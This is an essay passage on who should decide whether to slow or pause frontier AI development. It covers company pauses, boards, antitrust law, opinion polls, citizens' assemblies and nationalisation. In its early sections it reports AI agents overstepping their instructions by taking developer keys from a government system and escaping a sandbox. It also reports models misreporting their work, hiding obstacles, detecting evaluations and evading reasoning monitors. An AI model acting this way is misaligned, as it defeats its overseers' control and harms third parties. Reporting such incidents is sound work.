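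In late September OpenAI paused again. It halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). For example, some agents found developer keys for a Department of Education system, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future. It gave no date for resuming and no test that anyone else could apply. The company later gave a different trigger for the pause, saying that an agent had escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which it trains models.

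The strongest example of restraint came two days later, when OpenAI dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gave two reasons for the decision: the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

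OpenAI's pause in August is the best case for leaving the decision with companies. Its own researchers found the problem before any customer could encounter it, and the company gave up a more capable product as a result. A regulator would probably have learned of the problem later and might have needed months to act. Staff pressure may also keep executives careful. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused.

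OpenAI cancelled a release but kept making its models more capable. It moved its effort to future models that it expected to be more capable than the cancelled one, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. As a result, customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned.

It isn't clear that waiting produced a much safer model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, the last version it had released, but scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests, the new model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's technical report, which Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, adds that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and was sometimes better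 at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Companies seem to have required roughly that a new model behave no worse than the last one. That rule is sensible for a software company, but it is too weak for AI that keeps getting more capable, because a model that deceives its users as often as its predecessor did is more dangerous if it can do far more.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards described in a 186-page report it had published. On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some work after three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios, it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It wanted time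 to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most of the training had resumed by then.

The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since Anthropic never stopped a whole model. But the public heard about the pauses only when they were mostly over, so nobody outside the company could have compared its statements in August with its actions at the time.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, assigned safeguard and security work to researchers who normally work on pretraining, and had product teams put new features on hold. Teams had to meet set security criteria before they could return to their old jobs. This is better than pausing for a fixed number of weeks, because the pause lasts until the work is done. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who wanted predictable pacing, complained to Fortune that the companies still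 seemed to lack serious preventative controls, which the extra time was supposed to produce.

The pretraining delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is unusual because no incident, failed test or crossed threshold prompted it. He said Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had also paused some model launches.

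Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this is only a slight underestimate. The figure is so low because researchers can keep testing ideas and improving their existing models while the big run is on hold, so the run starts later but probably from a better position.

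Both men could be right, because six weeks may use up a good part of a company's commercial lead and still give everyone else almost no extra time to prepare. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the benefits Amodei had in mind, better protection for the weights and a better-aligned model. Making the next model harder to steal is worthwhile even if it arrives on nearly the same date.

It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's share price doesn't prove much, but investors didn't panic. Under StanislavKrym's post about the delay, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had slowed down by about the same amount in the autumn, in which case Anthropic may have lost little ground. Another asked whether the company had just finished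 a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. That may be true, but a public record of how Anthropic used its computers would settle the question without an employee having to risk a career.

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The promise is an experiment that the company can end. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if maintained throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by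 only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

The total delay can exceed 14 days because the wait recurs with each new model. The waits don't simply add up, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme capabilities. Six full stops of 14 days would total 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure. Häggström writes that the offer's inadequacy "very nearly makes me speechless".

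In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Thirty-seven days is about a tenth of a year. He calls the wait a small first step and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every company. In Gould and Bostock's model, 60 days would still give only about four months.

### Boards, trustees and rewritten promises

Executives made these decisions, so it matters whether anyone inside a company can overrule them. The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI tried in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and said he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within a week (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*), and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board.

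The episode shows that a board's legal power gives it little control if the staff can leave together and a rich partner will hire them. It doesn't prove, as people often claim, that a board can't control an AI company, because the directors never properly explained the dismissal and weren't trying to stop a particular model. A board that cancelled a training run for a stated reason might get more support, especially from employees who shared its worries.

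OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This gives a formal veto to people who don't run the company. But their explicit power to halt covers releases, and much of the danger now comes from training and internal use.

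Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the Trust can choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic meant this as protection in case the Trust goes badly wrong. It also means the body meant to put the company's mission ahead of profit exists only as long as enough owners accept it. Neither the Trust nor OpenAI's committee seems to have publicly overruled an executive who wanted to go ahead.

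If boards rarely intervene, restraint depends mostly on written commitments, and both companies have loosened theirs. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause whenever it could train more powerful models but couldn't yet follow its own safety procedures for them, except in extreme emergencies. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The Next Web reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic weakened the pledge, withheld its most powerful model from the public, released that model anyway, and filed to sell shares.

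Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. An unconditional promise to pause could make the world more dangerous if pausing alone let a less careful developer take the lead. But the new condition makes the promise binding mainly when Anthropic is well ahead and has the least to lose by stopping. In a close race, when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest, the company only has to consider pausing.

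OpenAI moved in the same direction. Under its 2023 framework, it would not further develop any model that remained above the second-highest risk level after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, it can continue developing a model at the highest level, Critical, once adequate safeguards are in place. It can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, as long as it says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Both companies have made their promises depend on what their rivals do. That's understandable in a race, but it gives the least careful developer some control over everyone else's standards.

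Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. That seems to be a fair description of both companies, and such a mixed record is a poor reason to rely on either.

### Asking for limits together

Companies that don't want to stop alone could agree to stop together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and a later copy has 1,386 names. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI research may soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down by themselves.

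They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they promise nothing on behalf of their employers. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and that no actor is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, supported the idea but warned that it works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

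The testimony in the statement is hard to dismiss because it comes from people whose income depends on AI progress and describes the same trap as the formal models of racing. The statement also weakens the argument that companies can manage the problem themselves, since many of their senior scientists have asked governments to help.

The executives followed in September. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of them their chips, had come out against a slowdown. Agreement of this kind commits no company to anything until somebody specifies who has to slow down, by how much and from when.

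The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brought the government into the decision. It is dated 29 September, the day AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. Amodei describes the accord as advocating industry-wide steps similar to those Anthropic had already taken, such as admitting embedded evaluators. Companies that ignore the accord face no penalty, and they had little reason to expect Trump to add one. Condon reported that he had told reporters only days before that the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes".

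OpenAI made the most ambitious proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman say they would give up superintelligence altogether if building it meant people lost control of the future, and they think every frontier developer should promise the same.

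They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability p₁ to the first word of a passage, p₂ to the second and so on up to the Nth, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Perplexity appeals to companies because it takes little compute to calculate and they can compare scores that use the same text and units.

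Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most worrying, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore respect the limit and still build a far more dangerous model.

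The larger gaps are political. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That's a little harsh, because OpenAI has accepted in principle that some AI shouldn't be built until its developer can demonstrate adequate safeguards. A legislator could use that admission, but it doesn't currently oblige anyone to do anything.

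### The antitrust obstacle

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid firm agreements. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several developers agree to delay their next models, customers get a worse product than they would have had under competition, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

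Antitrust law may not excuse a pact between AI companies to slow down, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' society whose members had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court replied that the law doesn't let competitors justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument that AI companies should agree to slow down because racing is dangerous seems similar.

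Antitrust law is a narrower obstacle than executives sometimes suggest. A company that pauses alone has made no agreement with competitors that could break the law. Rivals can usually share safety research or help write technical standards with little legal risk, and American law protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict them all. The risk is greatest for a private agreement on how fast companies may advance, which is also the measure that would help most. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

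On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They regard the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

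The plaintiffs may struggle if public statements are their only evidence, since executives can share an opinion without having made a deal. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of meetings where they might make one. A formal exemption from antitrust law doesn't seem close either. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

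Antitrust law therefore gives some unexpected support to Yudkowsky and Soares. A company may lawfully stop on its own, which does little good, but companies that try to stop together risk a lawsuit unless the government approves or requires it. For companies to keep the decision and also coordinate, the law would have to change first, and that would already involve the government in the decision.

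### Would they stop for longer?

Executives decide whether to stop based on what they believe about their models, and the evidence they rely on has serious gaps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's case for going ahead in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that there was a low risk, as of July, of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

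METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. This is a problem even if everyone at Anthropic is honest. A model that is safe because it's weak stops being safe as it improves, and if the tests can't detect the change, executives who intend to stop may not realise that they should.

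Axios reported in November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If so, cancelling a release, the most visible sacrifice either company has made, leaves much of the danger in place.

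The public record is also incomplete, and probably makes the companies look more cautious than they are. They announce pauses, but not the times when executives overrule a worried researcher and carry on. Some restraint may go unreported too, as Anthropic's summer pauses did for weeks, but companies that face lawmakers and nervous customers have good reason to publicise their caution.

OpenAI and Anthropic have given up weeks of work and a finished product, which counts against the idea that competition leaves executives no choice. But in every case, the company had some idea of what would let it continue, such as better monitoring or a better-behaved successor. Neither has faced a danger it didn't know how to fix, which might mean stopping for years while a rival went on. OpenAI still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Amodei still considers a general pause undesirable.

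Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic ever concludes that AI can't be built safely, but the promise lets the company accept considerable risk before reaching that conclusion. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended the company with an illustrative example in which its leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet. By the same reasoning, it would remain a bad bet until Anthropic's own chance fell below 60%. A company that thought this way could knowingly run up to a 40% risk of disaster and still sincerely believe it was making the world safer.

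## Choosing who should decide instead

A company that knowingly takes a 40% risk of disaster imposes that risk on eight billion people, and it has asked almost none of them. This is the main moral objection to company control, and it would apply even if every executive were careful and honest.

### Consent to a risk everyone shares

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has started to lift. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Eight billion lives were at stake in that decision, nobody could reliably estimate the danger, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people at risk.

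Häggström thinks the bigger stakes call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. But the stakes include the benefits, and a very capable AI could do far more good than saving a few people five minutes, so Altman's bet isn't obviously as bad as the driver's. The lack of consent is harder to dismiss, because the driver has no right to make a bad bet with the passengers' lives, even if they may make it themselves.

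*Principles for the AGI Race*, which Saunders wrote after three years of alignment work at OpenAI, proposes rules for anyone whose decision might cause a disaster. One is to seek "as broad and legitimate authority" as the circumstances allow. At a minimum, that means involving people with no money or power at stake. When the risk falls on the whole world, it ideally means involving the public and people in other countries. Another rule is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders wouldn't accept benefits only 1.1 times as large as the harms, but might accept benefits ten times as large.

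OpenAI fell short of this standard. Saunders recalls that when the company was drafting its first risk framework, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a system at the Critical level. OpenAI then promised not to deploy such systems, but its chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough.

The executives partly agree that others should decide. Amodei told *60 Minutes* he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Fortune, 2025). Asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board, but Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI never did this.

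Häggström asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Consent can't require everyone to agree, because if each person had a veto, Häggström writes, no project that affects many people could ever go ahead, and the technological progress that made the world rich would stop. Häggström would want collective consent even if superintelligence were safe, because it would still transform work and the rest of society.

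Whoever gives that consent has to consider the whole series of models. Suppose a 2% chance of extinction were acceptable for one release. If 35 releases each carried that risk independently, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. Keeping the total risk at 2% would mean limiting each release to about 0.06%. No company can limit the total alone, because its rivals' releases add to it.

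### Property, enterprise and the cost of waiting

Owning something has never included a right to endanger the neighbours with it. The law restricts how people store dynamite on their own land, and makes them pay if it goes off. This is a problem for defenders of company control who argue that a developer needs no one's permission because it pays for its computers, hires willing staff and sells to willing customers. The developer also couldn't pay for the harm afterwards if an accident killed everyone.

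Still, people impose risks on one another all the time without asking. Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians, for example. Most of us put up with this because the risk is small, we impose much the same risk in return, and we all benefit from roads. The risk from superintelligence isn't small, by many developers' own estimates, and hardly anyone could impose a similar risk in return.

The argument from free enterprise is better. Much of what people now value came from inventors who didn't need a committee's approval, and a government that can refuse a technology may do so to protect an established industry. Having several competing companies also keeps power from being concentrated in one place. Companies know their own models best and can act on a problem at once, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. These are good reasons not to require permission for software in general, but they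 are weaker for superintelligence, because the companies themselves say that competition is pushing them to move too fast and have asked governments to help.

Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence that went well would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, equal to about 0.4% of the people now alive. If we count only the living and treat every death alike, the delay is worth it when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. That is a modest reduction to expect from a year of safety research if the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10%. But the delay would not be worth it if nobody learned anything during that year, so it matters how the gatekeeper uses the time.

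People will disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for AI's benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2% chance of extinction because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Saunders thinks that even one in a thousand is probably too high. Someone with a fatal disease might reasonably accept more than Aaronson, and the parent of a small child much less. Not everyone wants what the developers are offering, either. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, which found that they don't find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Technical expertise can't determine whose number is right, which is a reason to treat the acceptable risk as a political decision.

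### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls show that most Americans want AI development to go slower, but the size of that majority depends a lot on the question asked. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five polls sponsored by news organisations and Quinnipiac University.

| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |
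| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
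| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether Americans are adopting AI too fast, too slowly or at a reasonable speed | 59% too quickly |

Quinnipiac found two and a half times as many people who wanted to stop AI development as CBS had found about a week earlier. The news may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI disclosed around the time of the Quinnipiac poll that its agents had probed government websites. But the wording probably explains most of it. Quinnipiac offered a stop that would last until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, which sounds prudent. CBS offered "stop development" without giving a reason or an end point, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. The same person could support Quinnipiac's temporary stop and reject the open-ended one in the CBS poll.

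These questions are about speed, and few pollsters have asked about superintelligence itself. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette did in a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters. It defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% could include both people who object to superintelligence itself and people who object only to companies building it. Anyone choosing a new decision-maker would want to know how many are in each group.

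*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, which found agreement across the parties that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation just launched by Alex Bores, a Democrat whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Hardly anyone would choose billionaires over the public, and voters might have answered quite differently if the choice had been between "elected politicians" and "the engineers who understand it". The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, which is far from the informed election that Häggström asks for.

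Americans seem to want the government to take charge of AI, but they don't much trust the one they have. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and support for protecting workers was equally strong (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Yet 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

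In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) says polls can give only broad indications of what the public would accept. That seems right. Polls are good evidence that the public hasn't agreed to the present arrangement, but they offer little guidance on what should replace it.

### Regulators, courts, legislatures and international bodies

A decision-maker's speed matters less than what developers may do while it decides. A slow body delays superintelligence if developers need its permission to build, but gives them time to build it if they may go ahead until someone stops them. So critics who call public bodies too slow to govern AI are often giving a reason to require permission, though the same slowness means that such a rule would long delay the technology's benefits if it turned out to be safe.

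| Holder | Source of legitimacy | Expertise | Speed | Incentive to say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A statute, and appointees who answer to elected politicians | Can hire specialists, but relies on developers for data | Days in an emergency, months for a full review | Lobbying and future industry jobs, against fear of blame |
| Court | Independence and public reasons | Low, relies on expert witnesses | Days for a temporary order, years for a final ruling | Weak |
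| Legislature | Elections | Low, apart from staff and hearings | Months to years | Donors, growth and fear of foreign rivals |
| Citizens' assembly | Random selection and informed debate | Low at first, better after briefing | Months | Weak, but organisers can steer it |
| Publicly owned project | The government that owns it | Very high | As fast as a company | Very strong |
| International body | The consent of member states | High if states lend their specialists | Slow, unless states agree emergency powers in advance | Depends on which states expect to win |

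A regulator is the only one of these that could plausibly judge one training run after another, but regulators learn most of what they know from the companies they regulate. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Regulators can also be too cautious, because officials who approve a disaster lose their careers, while nobody can name the patients who would have lived if they had approved a treatment sooner. That caution is a fault with most products, but it is closer to what we want for a product that might kill everyone.

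Courts are badly placed to make the initial decision. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The collider circulated its first beam on 10 September, and the judge dismissed the case sixteen days later for lack of jurisdiction. Physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe, but the court never weighed them. Judges are more useful for checking whether a regulator has followed the law.

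A legislature has the best claim to set the acceptable level of risk, since that is a political choice and voters can remove the people who make it. But it would be very bad at reviewing individual models, and its legitimacy is limited to its own country. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so if Congress decided, about 96% of the people at risk would have no say.

That is the argument for an international body, and it follows directly from Saunders's rule about broad authority. The body would be only as good as its voting rules. If any member state could block a halt, each state would have the veto that Yudkowsky and Soares want to take from the companies. If any member could refuse permission to build, the body would almost always refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares want that outcome, but people who expect superintelligence to go well fear it.

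### Landemore's citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population. Its members hear from experts, argue with one another and make recommendations. The OECD had counted almost 600 such assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*. An assembly in Ireland considered abortion, and about a year and a half after it first met, voters changed the constitution in a 2018 referendum.

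The political theorist Hélène Landemore has done most to apply the idea to AI. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early case for it, and Landemore still thinks the best option would be in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. But that would take years. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a version that could start at once, in three tiers:

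1. Chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, what nobody should ever allow it to do, and who should govern it. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI, showing where regions disagree.
2. People from around the world debate the draft online in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct the models' reasoning.
3. Local and national assemblies meet, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

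Each tier is slower and more representative than the one before, so an earlier tier could be used if time ran out. The companies have already run small versions. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans in 2023 and tested a model on them, and Meta held online deliberations with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022.

The obvious worry is that the first tier would run on the products of the companies whose power is in question. Landemore admits that people who use chatbots aren't a fair sample of humanity and that the models' own values would affect the results. An Economist investigation of 25 models found that their values were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed in 88 countries. Landemore replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. This is a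 fair reply if the later tiers happen, but if superintelligence arrives first, the first draft will never be corrected.

The constitution also wouldn't bind anyone. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments face some consequences for flouting it. So the proposal would let people say what they want, but somebody else would still have to make the decision.

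In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (September 2026) give an assembly a more direct part in slowing development. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and hunters go after hares only when they stop trusting one another.

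Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare is worth 3. A hunter should stay if there is more than a 30% chance that all the others will. With one partner who is 70% likely to stay, the hunter should stay. With four such partners, the chance that all of them stay is 0.7^4, or 24%, so the hunter should leave. If something raised the hunter's confidence in each partner to 90%, the chance would be 66%, and the hunter should stay.

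Landemore and Tang want that confidence to come from inspections and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the developers pick them and set their thresholds. An assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and states might reassure both. Its randomly chosen members couldn't tell whether a company was training in secret, so they would depend on inspectors for the facts, but they would have nothing to gain by lying about what the inspectors found.

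The claim that coercion isn't needed is too optimistic. It holds if developers all prefer slowing down together to taking the lead, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model at intermediate levels of danger. But when developers think the danger is lower, each does better by racing whatever the others do, and a witness would only report that everyone was racing.

Other critics find the approach too limited. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that the deliberations OpenAI offered to fund were "too anodyne", with representative people calmly discussing questions that the companies find a nuisance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls for research beyond random selection and deliberation, the ideas AI companies have chosen to fund. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) welcomes democratic processes commissioned by companies, governments and multilateral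 bodies. But a company that commissions an assembly can choose its topic, and no company has yet asked an assembly whether the company should stop building superintelligence.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes an American version, a council of 100 people who would serve for two years after three months of briefing. They would not draft constitutions for AI, but would select three from a pool submitted partly by the frontier developers. The briefing addresses the members' lack of expertise, but the pool gives the companies influence again, since members can't choose an option that nobody submitted.

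*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* offers the most sensible division of work. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should act within limits an assembly set beforehand, and an assembly can judge afterwards whether they did. For example, an assembly could decide that a 1% chance of extinction is too high, and a regulator would work out whether a particular model poses that much risk.

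### Public ownership and the Act of 1946

Every option discussed so far leaves the companies privately owned. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that this is the mistake. Ackerman regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction, controlled by a handful of thoroughly untrustworthy "tech oligarchs". Outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or exaggerating to inflate their share prices, and Ackerman thinks they shouldn't have to guess.

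One of Ackerman's examples is a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators would block a model's release only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50. That isn't quite fair, because a threshold for government intervention doesn't legalise everything below it, and the victims' families could still sue. But the example does show that, as long as AI companies are private, they can help decide how much harm a model must threaten before the government steps in.

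Unlike regulation, nationalisation could also merge the American developers into one project, so they would have no reason to race one another. In the earlier example of five developers, merging them would cut the chance of disaster from 41% to 10%, if the single project were as likely to err as each company had been.

The United States has done something like this before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear work from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members were appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The Commission took ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could make it. The Act abolished private patents on nuclear weapons and on making fissionable material, compensated the patent owners, and made most information on these subjects secret from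 the start. Companies stayed on as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State but couldn't own the plutonium or decide what to do with it.

Congress later gave up much of this control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and patent civilian inventions, and in 1964 Congress let them own the fuel. The government kept control of weapons, but released civilian nuclear power once it thought it could separate the two. This is an encouraging precedent for people who worry that public ownership would be permanent.

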